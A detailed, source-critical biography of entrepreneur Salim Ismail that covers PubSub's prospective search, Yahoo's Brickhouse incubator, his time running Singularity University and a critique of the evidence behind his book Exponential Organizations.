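# Salim Ismail: a professional biography

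## Physics degree, PubSub and Yahoo, 1989 to 2008

Salim Ismail (born 1965) is an Indian-born Canadian entrepreneur, author and speaker. He was the first executive director of Singularity University, a teaching organisation in California, and later founded OpenExO, a company that sells training, coaching and consulting. People who follow debates about AI mostly come across him through a podcast and keynote speeches in which he tells companies how AI will affect them.

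A few terms recur in that work. An exponential technology is one whose performance for a given price keeps doubling at roughly regular intervals, as computing power has. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though there is no agreed test for it. The singularity is the predicted point after which machine intelligence changes society too fast to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea.

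Most biographies of Ismail repeat text that he or his organisations supplied. The bookseller's profile at Porchlight Books, *Salim Ismail*, credits his company PubSub with having "laid some of the foundation for the real-time web". Wikipedia's article on him uses the same words, so the two amount to one source. The Wikipedia article also carries a notice that somebody may have created or edited it in return for undisclosed payments, though the notice doesn't show that Ismail paid anyone. For the years up to 2008, the bloggers and trade reporters who wrote about his companies at the time are a better source.

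### Early life and first businesses

Ismail comes from Hyderabad and moved to Toronto at the age of ten. He graduated from the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, in 1989 with a degree in theoretical physics. There is a little evidence for the degree outside his own publicity. In *PubSub's speed unmatched on the Internet*, Tanglao (2006), a friend who attended the same high school and university, reposted part of an interview that describes Ismail as a Waterloo physics graduate. Tanglao did not correct the description, though he wrote that the two of them were in "different engineering programs".

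After Waterloo, Ismail worked in Europe, first as a software architect for the computer services firm CSC and then as a consultant at ITIM Associates in London. By 1999 he was in New York as chief operating officer of New York Business Forums, though Wikipedia's article cites no source for this job.

He founded the New York Grant Company in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, to help local businesses obtain federal grants. The source usually cited for the firm is Joseph P. Fried's article *A Guide Through the Government Maze*, published in the *New York Times* in May 2005. According to profiles of Ismail at the XPRIZE Foundation and CNBC, the firm had more than 400 clients and obtained more than $12 million in grants in its first year. That is about $30,000 a client, which is plausible, but a speaker's profile is weak evidence for it. The same profiles have him running the grant company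 until 2005, so he must have run two companies at once for about three years.

### PubSub and prospective search

The other company was PubSub Concepts, which Ismail and the engineer Bob Wyman founded in New York in 2002. The Alarm Clock's profile *PubSub* (2005) lists Ismail as chief executive and Wyman as chief technology officer, and gives Wyman's earlier employers as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in the 1980s and Microsoft in the 1990s. Wyman supplied the engineering, while Ismail did much of the selling and said of the company, "We are the other half of Google, and we complement them."

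He used "the other half" to mean prospective search, which stores a user's query and checks each new item against it, instead of searching what is already indexed. Suppose a lawyer in 2005 wants to follow copyright reform in Canada. On PubSub's home page, she types "copyright" and "Canada" and clicks a button to start tracking. No results appear yet, because the engine has stored her query but has not checked any documents. An hour later, a blogger in Ottawa publishes a post about a copyright bill, and the blog's feed (a machine-readable list of its latest posts) brings the text to PubSub. The engine checks the post against its stored queries, finds both of her words, and adds the post to her own feed, which she can read in a newsreader or a browser sidebar. The engine can then discard the post, but it keeps her query to check against later posts.

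Google, by contrast, used a crawler to copy web pages into an index, which recorded the pages that contained each word. When the lawyer types the same two words into Google, it looks them up in the index, returns the matching pages and does not run the search again. If the Ottawa post went up after the crawler's last visit, she misses it. Malcolm Pollack, who worked at PubSub, put the delay at days or weeks for some pages, while items in his own PubSub sidebar were usually less than a minute old.

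Wyman had explained the difference in an April 2004 blog post, which Jain (2004) relayed in *Retrospective vs Prospective Search*. Ordinary search runs each new query against existing documents, whereas prospective search checks each new document against stored queries. Ordinary search misses anything published after the query is run, and PubSub could not show the lawyer anything published before she subscribed. Wyman therefore advised people to search the archive first and then set up a standing query.

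The difficulty is speed, because the system must match every new item against every stored query. Pearson estimated the load in *PubSub "Hyperbole number"*, a programmer's blog post from August 2005. PubSub then had a little over 300,000 subscriptions and took in about 1.5 million items a day, or roughly 500 billion pairings a day. Allowing for busy hours, Pearson gave a single computer ten milliseconds per item, or about 80 processor cycles per subscription, which is too few to test the subscriptions one at a time.

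Pearson guessed that the solution was to index the queries by filing each subscription under the rarest word it required. The lawyer's query might be filed under "copyright", and the engine would then look for "Canada" only in posts that contained "copyright". Pearson didn't know whether PubSub worked this way, but computer scientists published a similar design in 2006, so the approach was at least sound. Wyman hinted that a single machine did all of PubSub's matching.

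Ismail told an interviewer that no one could equal PubSub's "three billion matches per second". PubSub counted every test of one item against one query as a match, whether or not the two fitted. At 500 billion tests a day, it would have averaged about six million a second, about one five-hundredth of the rate Ismail gave. Wyman called the larger figure a benchmark, so it was presumably the engine's maximum speed. It doesn't measure how many useful alerts people received, which is the number Pearson asked for.

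The source counts also came from the company, and they grew steadily. In November 2004, PubSub monitored nearly 6.5 million sources, of which just over 3.5 million were active, according to Search Engine Watch's *managing the firehose of real time information* (2004). By March 2005, The Alarm Clock reported that it covered over 9 million weblogs, more than 50,000 internet newsgroups and all filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Information Today's *PubSub Government Tracks Political Discussion on Blogs and Web* (2005) put the number of blogs at 10 million in June, and a PubSub press release (2005) reported more than 16 million blogs and syndicated sites in October. If the share of inactive sources was the same as in 2004, a little over half of those 16 million were still publishing.

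PubSub was hard to use. The Search Engine Watch reviewer set up a query with the names of the popular search engines and got a flood of posts that merely mentioned Google or contained a Yahoo address. One reader of Battelle Media's *Grokking PubSub and Data Lock In* (2005) complained of seeing the same news agency story from five or six sites. Wyman replied in the comments that the company had first made the system work and now had to make it easy to use. PubSub also did not have much of a business. In late 2004 Wyman was still watching other firms make the mistakes in feed advertising, and the following spring the company had yet to choose between advertising and a subscription fee.

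### The founders' dispute and the sale

Ismail left PubSub in March 2006. Writers Write's *PubSub CEO Steps Down* (2006) quotes the company's announcement that he was "no longer with the company" and had resigned from the board. The announcement gave no reason. Constantine Gus Spathis, who had been working at PubSub for more than six months, took over as chief executive. Ismail wrote on his blog that he was planning a holiday, and the technology press carried many rumours of an imminent sale of the company.

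In June Wyman wrote "Our days are numbered" in a post that Hobson quoted at length in *PubSub's numbered days*. He said that others had blocked a merger and kept the company from raising equity, leaving it unable to keep paying salaries or pay off $3 million of debt. The merger may have been with KnowNow, another software company, since Malik mentions in *Something Simpler Acquires PubSub Assets* that talks with KnowNow fell apart that year.

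The available evidence doesn't establish how much Ismail was to blame for PubSub's troubles. Scott, in *PubSub Problems*, read Wyman's post as tying at least some of them to Ismail and the fallout from his leaving, but added that this was only Wyman's side and that he had seen nothing from Ismail. Kennedy, in *PubSub has about three days to live*, found the post too accusatory for a man with a 39% stake to protect, and suggested that shareholder agreements with employees might have been holding up the money instead. Pollack, who was inside the company, blamed "bitter strife between the company's founding officers" for frightening off the investors but didn't say who was at fault. The feud did the company great harm, but the only detailed account of it came from Wyman, while he was pleading for a rescuer.

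There were other reasons to doubt PubSub's future. Hobson had run the same searches on PubSub and on Technorati, a rival blog search engine, and got largely the same results. One of his readers pointed out that the real difference was speed, which perhaps only stock traders and similar users needed. Pollack remembers a much more promising company, with leading venture capital firms queuing up to invest. Both accounts could be right, since venture capitalists have often wanted to invest in products that most people didn't need.

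In August 2007 a Vancouver start-up, Something Simpler, bought PubSub's intellectual property, equipment and trademarks, but not the company itself. Malik's sources described the deal as equity in exchange for assets, and Polygon, a PubSub investor, also invested in Something Simpler. Ian Bell, Something Simpler's founder, wrote that he had acquired "a number of the assets" from "the asset holder", which suggests that PubSub no longer owned them. He planned a relaunch for early 2008. A supporter, in Bmann Consulting's *PubSub will be Something Simpler* (2007), still thought the old engine was better than Google's alerts, but said that presenting it to users in a friendly way remained a problem.

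PubSub was named after "publish/subscribe", an arrangement in which a program announces a change and every program that has asked to hear of it gets a notice. The idea was not new in 2002. Battelle Media reports that Apple, DEC and others had built such systems years earlier, and that Wyman had written one himself at DEC. His and Ismail's contribution to the real-time web, on which news reaches people as it happens, was to try to do this for the whole web, starting with blogs, and the attempt worked technically.

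There is little evidence of PubSub's influence after that. In *Pubsub Adoption*, Saint-Andre (2007) was still explaining in August of that year why publish/subscribe over XMPP, an open messaging standard, had not taken off. Willison noted in *The Pushbutton Web* that developers' excitement about real-time publishing in 2009 came from two other tools, PubSubHubbub and webhooks. PubSubHubbub, an open protocol for pushing out feed updates, is separate from Ismail's company despite the similar name. Webhooks let one site call another as soon as something changes. Both tools deal with delivery, whereas PubSub specialized in matching, and its engine was proprietary. The company can fairly be called an early and capable example of real-time filtering. Calling it a "foundation" would require evidence that a later system adopted its code or design, and the biographies don't mention one.

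### Confabb and Yahoo's Brickhouse

In 2006 Ismail and four others founded Confabb, a website for finding and reviewing conferences. They had about $200,000 from early investors, including the blogging pioneer Dave Winer. By his own count, it was Ismail's seventh start-up. He remained its chairman when he joined Yahoo in March 2007.

Ismail's job was to run Brickhouse, Yahoo's internal incubator for new products in San Francisco. Caterina Fake, a co-founder of the photo-sharing site Flickr, which Yahoo bought in 2005, had set up Brickhouse in late 2006 within the Advanced Development Division of Bradley Horowitz, a Yahoo vice-president. Jana (2007), in *Brickhouse*, reports that Fake wanted to preserve Flickr's start-up culture inside a slower parent company. The profile at Porchlight Books says Ismail "built and ran" the unit, but an early report, Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Creating "Brickhouse"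 Internal Incubator To Keep Talent*, already described Fake as in charge, and ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for March 16, 2007* (2007) named her as the unit's creator in the notice of Ismail's hiring.

When the technology site TechCrunch called Fake the interim head, she objected on her blog that she would remain the strategic lead while Ismail took the operational role, according to Search Engine Watch's article *Yahoo Puts Addition on Brickhouse*. She also said that people who knew both big companies and start-ups were hard to find.

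Some biographies also wrongly list Yahoo Pipes, a free tool for gathering and mixing feeds from many websites, among Ismail's launches. Yahoo released Pipes in February 2007, the month before Ismail arrived. *Yahoo Builds “Brickhouse”*, published in Search Engine Watch that February, described it as the first product of Fake's programme. Pipes was popular enough to crash on its first day, and it remained Brickhouse's best-known product.

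Jana's article gives the fullest account of Brickhouse under Ismail. Any of Yahoo's 13,000 employees could propose a product, and up to 200 proposals came in each month. A council of five executives, including the founders Jerry Yang and David Filo, reviewed the best five to ten. Ismail said that earlier suggestions had tended to be one-liners, but employees now sent in screenshots, mock-ups and lists of likely obstacles. He told Jana that the aim was to develop an idea and present it to senior management quickly.

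By that measure, the best example was Fire Eagle, a service that let people share their location with friends and other websites. The team developed it in three months, about 65% less time than Yahoo's fastest ordinary product, which would have taken eight or nine months. Jana's November article described Fire Eagle as still to come.

On joining, Ismail had told TechCrunch that Brickhouse would release four to six products in the coming year. Six months later Valleywag, Gawker Media's Silicon Valley gossip site, called Pipes the unit's only notable release, and Gawker's *Escape from the Brickhouse* printed an email from an unnamed former employee who had found the pace "like molasses". The email is weak evidence because its writer was anonymous and disgruntled, but the remark about releases is harder to dismiss, and Horowitz more or less conceded it in his reply. In *Valleywag fishes, Brickhouse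 thriving!* (2007), on his blog Elatable, he promised three or four major initiatives before the end of the year and described them as the first full cycle of the Brickhouse model. He added that Pipes had "graduated" from the unit several quarters before. Together with Jana's report, this means that Ismail spent most of 2007 managing products in development, and that the case that he launched products at Yahoo is weaker than his biographies suggest.

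Ismail left Yahoo in February 2008, the month it cut about 1,000 jobs. TechCrunch reported on 12 February that he had left voluntarily while the company was offering layoff packages. Valleywag ran the headline "Yahoo fires Salim Ismail, far too late", then asked him in a second post to leave the industry. ClickZ's *Some Yahoos Jump, Some Are Pushed as Layoffs Commence* counted him among those laid off, though it misspelled his name as "Ismael" and misnamed his unit "Brickfish". Yahoo did not respond to ClickZ's request for comment.

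TechCrunch and ClickZ may be describing the same event, since a reporter could easily include a manager who volunteered for a package in a list of layoffs. Only Valleywag reported that he was dismissed for poor work, and the site was plainly hostile to him. A voluntary exit seems more likely, though it isn't certain. His superior, Horowitz, left at about the same time. ClickZ listed Horowitz among those who had chosen to leave, reportedly for Google.

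Yahoo closed Brickhouse in a further round of cuts in late 2008, less than a year after Ismail left, and designers argued about whether it should ever have existed. *Yahoo! Brickhouse Post*, written by someone who knew and admired many of the staff, called the design wrong from the start. It argued that a separate innovation unit has no place in the pipeline through which a company ships its products, and that everyone outside the unit concludes that their own work is drudgery. It favored Google's practice of giving all its engineers a fifth of their time for their own projects. Horowitz had taken the opposite position a year earlier, arguing that people who are good at starting a product are rarely the right people to run it inside a large company, so an incubator should expect them to move on.

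## Running Singularity University, 2008 to 2013

Ismail left Yahoo in February 2008, and by November he was running Singularity University. For part of that time he also had a stake in Ångströ, a small software company he co-founded with Rohit Khare, a specialist in search and social networks.

### Ångströ

Khare started Ångströ because Google Alerts, which notifies people when chosen keywords appear on the web, couldn't distinguish between people with the same name. In a blog post reproduced in The Register's *Google eats pseudo Swedish social startup* (2010), he wrote that 95% of his alerts about the entrepreneur Adam Rifkin concerned a Hollywood director of the same name. PubSub matched words very fast but had the same weakness.

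Ångströ tried to solve the problem with information from social networks. One of its services searched the web for news about a user's friends on Facebook, MySpace and LinkedIn (Boulton, 2010, *Google Buys Angstro to Fight Facebook*). A LinkedIn profile lists a person's job and employer, which is presumably how the software could tell the entrepreneur from the director. Another service added profile details to the caller ID on an internet phone system.

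The company started in 2006 or 2008, depending on what one counts. Khare wrote in August 2010 that it was almost four years old, and Digital Media Wire also gives 2006, naming the co-founders as Khare and "investor Salim Ismail". SiliconANGLE's *GoogleMe Gets Closer* (2010) dates the launch to 2008. Ismail was working on Confabb in 2006 and joined Yahoo in 2007, so he may have begun as a backer and taken a larger role only after leaving Yahoo.

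Google bought Ångströ in late August 2010. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Google confirmed the purchase but would not give the price. Ångströ had raised at least $225,000, and Boulton called it a "two-man startup". The deal was probably small and made largely to hire Khare for the social network Google was planning as a rival to Facebook.

Boulton also wrote that Ismail was moving to Google, which seems to be a misreading. In a farewell post, Khare thanked users on behalf of "Salim and I" but mentioned only "my new role at Google". In October Ismail was still at Singularity University. His biographies are right that he sold a company to Google, though by then he had been running something else for almost two years. Weintraub (2010), in *Google Friday buys*, credited the start-up to Khare and did not mention Ismail.

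### How Singularity University began

The idea for the school came from Peter Diamandis, a physician and entrepreneur who headed the X Prize Foundation, which awards large cash prizes for advances in technology. In 1987 he had co-founded the International Space University, a summer course for people entering the space industry. Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009) has the fullest account of what followed. Diamandis read Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and passed it to Robert Richards, another founder of the space course. They considered adding its ideas to that course, then decided the subject was big enough for a university. Diamandis approached Kurzweil in late 2007 (over dinner, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*).

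By mid-2008 the founders had hired two "architects" to plan the school. On 20 September they held a founding conference at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, where Ismail first became involved. Rough Type, a technology blog, describes the audience as hand-picked. Google co-founder Larry Page attended. The organisers used the meeting to recruit sponsors and settle the outline of the teaching.

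Kurzweil and Diamandis announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009. The launch press release, SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), lists five founders and mentions Ismail separately, as executive director. The five included Pete Worden, the director of Ames, whom NASA (2009) had also named as a founder. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) listed him among the people behind the project. NASA then clarified that Worden had only hosted the conference and given advice, and that no NASA employee at Ames had a financial interest in the school, which was leasing space there.

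Some writers also called Ismail a co-founder. Hardaway (2009) did so in *Singularity University*, a blog post about the first closing ceremony, and Ismail corrected her in the comments on 1 September. He wrote that he was "technically not a co-founder". The school was "Peter's brainchild", Bruce Klein and Susan Fonseca had laid the original foundation, and he had been running it since November. This comment is better evidence than any of his biographies, because he was turning down credit.

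Diamandis had hired Ismail, a manager with start-up experience who was not a follower of Kurzweil. In July 2009 Ismail told Popular Science that he knew only a little about Kurzweil's work and had not read any of his books.

### The first summer

Classes began on 29 June 2009 and ran for nine weeks, according to Singularity University's *SU names GSP-09 students* (2009). The 40 students came from 13 countries. Ismail told the Taipei Times (2009) that staff had reviewed more than 1,200 applications, which would mean the school took about one applicant in 30. Some of those 1,200 may never have applied, because Gelles (2009) used the same number for people who had "expressed interest in attending" in *A crash course in emerging technologies*, an April feature in the Financial Times that also ran in The Irish Times as *Saviours of mankind?*

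The fee was $25,000, including room and board. Forty students paying in full would have brought in $1 million, but Popular Science reported about two dozen scholarships. If those covered the whole fee, only about 16 students paid, for a total of around $400,000. Google contributed $250,000 as the first corporate sponsor. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis also thanked the investment firm ePlanet Ventures and a dozen "associate founders", a title the school gave to people who supplied money, time or contacts. More than 100 advisers and speakers taught without pay, among them the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the investor Peter Thiel. Their unpaid work helps explain how a school with three full-time employees in the spring could open in June.

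The course had three parts of roughly three weeks each. In the first, students heard eight to ten hours of lectures a day across ten fields. Seven were technical: AI and robotics; computer networks; biotechnology; nanotechnology; energy and the environment; space and the physical sciences; and medicine, including neuroscience and ways of enhancing the human body. The other three were forecasting; business and finance; and ethics, law and policy.

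In the second part, each student studied one unfamiliar subject in more depth. A nanotechnologist, for example, might study energy. In the third, students formed teams and planned a project that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. The school called this "ten to the ninth". Projects had to start from existing technology, which kept the more distant speculation out of the final presentations.

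There were four projects. Acasa wanted to print houses from concrete, Xidar to coordinate disaster relief through smartphones, and One Global Voice to help people in poor countries build services for basic mobile phones. The fourth, Gettaround, let car owners rent out their idle cars. Its team built a working iPhone application in a weekend and soon raised $250,000, and the project grew into the car-sharing company Getaround. Acasa's team asked for $10 million and 16 months to build a prototype and get regulatory approval, figures that one audience member called "optimistic", and was still looking for investors that autumn.

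The school gave no tests and set no papers. It has never been an accredited university, and KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singular University* describes it as unaccredited. Co-founder Diamandis wrote that it was meant to complement MIT, Stanford and Oxford, and co-founder Richards told Popular Science that it aimed to turn specialists into generalists.

Three-day and ten-day courses for executives followed in the autumn of 2009. By October 2010, Ismail was describing a seven-day course, held about once a quarter, for government leaders, executives and investors. The summer programme had grown to ten weeks. New Tech Post's *Salim Ismail and Singularity University* (2010) reported 1,600 applicants for 80 places, presumably in 2010, since the first class had only 40 students. Diamandis had planned for 120 students.

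### What Ismail said about promise and danger

In 2009 Ismail mostly presented the school as a way to keep up with scientific advances. "We're going to be focusing very much on the science, not the science fiction," he said in *The School of Future Knocks*, giving the example of printing living cells into artificial organs. When Gelles pressed him on whether students would produce solutions to global problems, he claimed less, saying that just bringing people up to date on all these advances would be "an accomplishment and a full-time job".

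The same feature contains Ismail's clearest early remark on the dangers. Gelles described the fear that machines cleverer than people would turn on their makers and wipe out humanity, an outcome Kurzweil thought possible but unlikely. Gelles then described a robot at Aberystwyth University, in Wales, that had formed a hypothesis and tested it by experiment without help. "This is going to happen," Ismail said, and the question was how to manage it. "We need to be a step ahead." It is unclear whether he meant robot scientists or machine intelligence in general. He said nothing about slowing the advance or about what being a step ahead would involve.

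AI risk had at most a small place in the teaching. AI was one of the ten fields and ethics was part of another, so a lecturer could easily have raised it. But Popular Science's reporter, who sat in on a class and returned for the closing presentations, mentions no session on the risks of AI. Diamandis doesn't mention one either in his account of the opening week. In the class the reporter attended, the teacher wrongly predicted a full simulation of a human brain by 2018, and the students nodded and went on typing.

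Ismail told the same reporter an anecdote that gives some idea of how the class handled other hazards. Students were discussing a proposal to cool the planet by spraying seawater into the air to deflect sunlight. The project would be expensive and take place in international waters, and nobody knew who would pay for it or manage it. One student suggested shaping the clouds like a Nike logo, or selling advertising on them aimed at airline passengers. Ismail offered this as an example of the interesting things going on. The suggestion was an ingenious way to fund the project, but it didn't address who would manage it.

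By October 2010 he had a broader theory, telling New Tech Post that financial crises, pandemics and climate change were "all rooted in accelerating factors" that the world's leaders did not understand, because people think linearly while technology grows exponentially. This made the subject his own school taught the remedy for nearly everything. People do tend to underestimate compound growth, but the theory is a weak explanation of the world's troubles. Pandemics and financial crises are much older than computers, and leaders can understand climate change and still disagree about who should pay to stop it.

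He was confident about forecasting, too. Students learned to plot technologies by how fast they were improving and how readily society was adopting them, and he rated 3D-printed houses high on both. They also compared the likely future with the preferred one and the "most unwelcome" one, and asked how to mitigate the bad outcomes. This was the closest his description of the course came to risk analysis. He said of phones, "we know exactly how much power those devices will have in ten years", but he thought people lacked the imagination to know what to do with it. When the interviewer asked what to watch in the near future, he named 3D printing, solar energy, and robotics along with Arduinos (cheap circuit boards for hobbyists), but not AI.

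### When he stopped running it

Ismail was executive director for about two years. New Tech Post still gave him that title on 5 October 2010. INKtalks' *Neil Jacobstein* lists Jacobstein, an AI specialist on the faculty, as president from October 2010 to October 2011. Singularity University then announced Rob Nail, a biotechnology entrepreneur, as chief executive and Jacobstein's successor. In the announcement, Kurzweil thanked Jacobstein for his leadership "during the last year". Ismail's tenure therefore ended in or very close to October 2010, consistent with the late 2010 date in Wikipedia's article on him. None of these sources gives a reason for his departure from the role.

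He stayed on as global ambassador, and his biographies began to combine the two jobs. In September 2011 the blogger Nikola Danaylov published an interview with him on Singularity Weblog, *We Are Already Gods, We Might As Well Start Acting As Such*. The biography beneath it credits him with three years of building the school, first as executive director and then as global ambassador. *Singularity University Global Ambassador Salim Ismail on Exponential Organizations*, a later interview on the site about the subject of his first book, credits him with six. Both figures are defensible if serving as ambassador counts as building the school, but a reader could easily conclude that he ran it for six years, three times as long as he did.

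Danaylov was also surprised that Ismail, after three years at Singularity University, was not a "singularitarian", a believer in the coming singularity.

### The school after Ismail

Singularity University began as a non-profit and still described itself as one when it appointed Nail. In 2013 it became Singularity Education Group, a California benefit corporation, which can pursue public aims as well as profit. It kept the old name for its courses.

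Google's support had meanwhile grown to $1.5 million a year. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the school had lost this money, and described allegations that a teacher had sexually assaulted a student, that an executive had aided a theft, and that the organisation had discriminated against staff. Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, disputed parts of the report. He said that Google had only reduced its funding for the summer programme, because the school had already decided to postpone and redesign it, and that Google still supported another of the school's projects. He also said that 14 staff had lost their jobs because the postponement left them without work.

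Nail replied that many of the allegations concerned the "predecessor organization" and people who were no longer there, and that outside audits had found the company's employment practices compliant. The predecessor was the non-profit, which Ismail, Jacobstein and Nail had led in turn. Nail did not date the allegations more precisely or mention Ismail, so his reply gives no reason to connect Ismail with them.

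The company raised $32 million from investors in 2018, but Nail left in November 2019 amid further staff cuts, according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. Erik Anderson, the chairman, became chief executive in January 2023. Aaron Vaccaro became president the same year, according to Whitworth University's *Aaron Vaccaro*. He came from WestRiver Group, Singularity University's lead investor since 2016. The company still sells executive programmes and has added online courses for people who can't attend in person. The experts it advertises in 2026 include Nell Watson, an engineer who writes on AI ethics and the safety of AI agents.

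## Exponential Organizations, OpenExO and board seats, 2014 to 2024

Ismail started writing *Exponential Organizations* in 2011, soon after he stopped leading Singularity University, and Diversion Books published it in October 2014. His co-authors were Michael Malone, a veteran Silicon Valley journalist, and Yuri van Geest, who represented Singularity University in the Netherlands. Most of the consulting, training and speaking Ismail has sold since then is based on the book.

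### The argument of the book

*Exponential Organizations* begins with a failed forecast. In the 1990s Iridium, a Motorola venture, spent about $5 billion on a satellite phone network because it assumed ground-based mobile networks would stay expensive and patchy. By the time the service opened in 1998, masts had become cheap and handsets small, and Iridium went bankrupt the next year. Ismail and his co-authors think most large companies plan as Iridium did, by projecting recent trends forward in a straight line.

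They also think most companies have the wrong structure. A hotel chain that wants another hundred rooms has to build them and hire people to clean them. Airbnb needs a hundred people to fill in a web form. Adding a room costs Airbnb almost nothing, so its supply of rooms can grow much faster than its staff. They call a company like this an exponential organization, or ExO, meaning that its output is at least ten times that of its peers because of how it uses technology and outside resources.

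Every ExO also needs a massive transformative purpose (MTP), a large public aim. Google's was to organise the world's information. In the model, the purpose gives outsiders a reason to help a company that relies on them but will never pay most of them a salary.

*Exponential Organizations* then lists ten attributes. Five concern resources outside the company, and their initials spell SCALE. The other five concern how the company runs itself, and their initials spell IDEAS. The book applies the list to companies including GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

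| Attribute | Meaning | At GitHub, around 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on demand | Freelancers and other outsiders in place of permanent employees | Outside programmers improved software that GitHub itself used |
| Community and crowd | Committed users, and the public beyond them, contribute work and ideas | Millions of programmers supplied code and reviewed each other's work |
| Algorithms | Software handles routine decisions | Software tracked each version of a file and combined changes from different people |
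| Leased assets | The company rents or borrows what it needs | Users, not GitHub, owned the projects on the site |
| Engagement | Rankings, prizes and feedback keep outsiders involved | Public profiles showed what each programmer had contributed |
| Interfaces | Set procedures sort what comes in from outside | A programmer proposed a change, and the project's owner accepted or refused it |
| Dashboards | All staff can see up-to-date figures | Staff could check how people were using the site |
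| Experimentation | Small, frequent tests replace long plans | Teams released small changes continually |
| Autonomy | Teams organise themselves | Staff chose their own projects and had few managers |
| Social technologies | Chat, shared documents and video calls speed up decisions | Staff worked largely through chat and GitHub's own site |

The procedure for proposing changes is a very good example of an interface, since it lets a stranger contribute to a project without putting the project at risk. Users' projects are a weaker example of a leased asset, because the company stores them for their owners and doesn't lease them.

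*Exponential Organizations* reported that GitHub had 109 times as many repositories (project folders) per employee as its peers. By 2016 GitHub had given up on working without managers but kept growing, which casts some doubt on one of the ten attributes. Microsoft agreed to buy it in 2018 for $7.5 billion.

*Exponential Organizations* does not require all ten attributes, however, and treats four as enough to make a company an ExO. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of attributes, including having none, 848 contain four or more. This makes the theory very hard to test, because it can explain almost any company's success after the fact.

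### How good is the evidence?

The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan named *Exponential Organizations* its book of the year for growth, innovation and leadership. The book's evidence is much weaker than the award might suggest.

*Exponential Organizations* draws on a study of about a hundred of the world's fastest-growing start-ups, along with interviews with executives and entrepreneurs, to identify what successful companies have in common. This method leaves out the failures. Suppose 2,000 start-ups open in the same year. 1,600 rely on freelancers and rented servers, as start-ups without much money tend to, and 400 do not. One in twenty succeeds in each group, which makes 80 successes in the first and 20 in the second. A researcher who interviews only the 100 successful founders will find that 80% of them used freelancers and rented servers, and may well conclude that this helped them succeed.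 The researcher would have to look at the 1,900 failures as well to find that it made no difference.

The tenfold figures also have problems, because *Exponential Organizations* uses different measures for different companies. It credits Airbnb with 90 times as many listings per employee as a hotel company, but much of that difference arises because Airbnb's hosts do the cleaning and hand over the keys, work that a hotel pays employees to do. For Tesla and the games company Valve, the book uses market value per employee, which reflects investors' expectations (or, for a private company like Valve, an estimate of what investors would pay) rather than what the company produces. Tangerine, a Canadian online bank, had seven times as many customers per employee as its peers, which is a large difference but less than tenfold.

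Two of the companies showcased in *Exponential Organizations* later failed. Quirky, which turned the public's ideas into household products, filed for bankruptcy in September 2015, less than a year after the book came out. Local Motors, which designed vehicles with the help of an online community, closed in early 2022. Many start-ups fail, so two failures don't disprove the theory, but they show that a company can have a purpose, a community and a very fast design process and still not make money.

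Scoring is another weak point. The *Exponential Organizations* questionnaire rates a company on each attribute, but many of the answers are matters of judgement. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), the business scholar Phil Rosenzweig argued that people who know a company is doing well also rate its culture and leadership highly. Staff who call their teams "autonomous" in a good year might call the same teams "chaotic" in a bad one.

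The second edition, *Exponential Organizations 2.0* (2023), which Ismail wrote with Malone and Peter Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, contains the closest thing to a reply. Ismail's group had scored the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, soon after the first edition came out. The second edition compares the highest and lowest scorers over the seven years to 2021 and reports that the highest scorers' shareholder returns were about 40 times as large. This design is much better than the original because the scores came before the results.

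The 40-fold figure is still weak evidence. A ratio of returns becomes very large when the lower return is close to zero. If the low scorers gained 5% and the high scorers 200%, the ratio is 40. If the low scorers gained 20% instead, the ratio falls to 10, even though the high scorers' gain is the same.

Industry matters even more, because technology companies naturally score well on algorithms, communities and dashboards, and those seven years were very good for technology shares and poor for oil companies. A fair test would compare high and low scorers within the same industry, using scores from people with no stake in the result. No independent study of that kind appears to exist. Until one does, the ten attributes are best treated as a checklist of things that fast-growing internet companies often do.

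### ExO Works and OpenExO

Ismail founded ExO Works in 2016 to sell the model to large companies. Its main product was the ExO Sprint, a ten-week programme for teams of a client's employees. Some teams looked for ways to adapt the existing business, while others designed new businesses outside it. At the end, the teams presented their ideas to senior management and asked for money to pursue them. Ismail had done something similar at Brickhouse, where employees' proposals went to a council of Yahoo executives.

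Ismail founded OpenExO with Kent Langley, a technologist. ExO Works did the consulting itself, while OpenExO built a network of outside consultants. It certified consultants and sprint coaches in the method and sold membership in a community where they could meet each other and potential clients. By relying on certified consultants, the company applied the "staff on demand" part of its own model.

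OpenExO's size is difficult to verify. Genius Group (2024), a Singapore education company planning to merge with OpenExO, described it in a March 2024 press release as a community of 36,000 "educators, entrepreneurs and enterprises", but did not separate paying members from people who had merely signed up. Roger Hamilton, Genius Group's chief executive, also said that OpenExO's consultants and coaches were in demand with Accenture, Unilever, Procter & Gamble, Vodacom, Boston Scientific and Dubai's electricity and water authority, and with governments including those of Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Colombia, but he did not say what any of them had bought.

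Genius Group's count of its own users is a reason for caution. The same press release gave a figure of 5.4 million. In its *Form 20-F* for 2024, the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company counted 3.8 million students on its learning platform at the end of that year, after growth of 9%. The larger number may have included people from its other businesses. About 3.7 million of the students used the platform for free, and only 63,000 had become paying students.

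There is no comparable breakdown for OpenExO, and no reliable public figure for its income. The merger announcement included neither OpenExO's revenue nor the value of the deal.

### XPRIZE and Rokk3r Fuel

In March 2017 Ismail joined the board of the XPRIZE Foundation, Diamandis's prize-giving organisation. Its best-known prize, awarded in 2004, was $10 million for the first privately built spacecraft to carry a person to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Such prizes are a very pure example of the ExO idea of the crowd. They appeal to donors because only a team that succeeds gets the prize money, while the competitors raise their own funds and often spend more than the prize is worth.

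Ismail was still on the board in March 2024, according to Genius Group. XPRIZE's website had a profile of him two years later, so he probably still serves.

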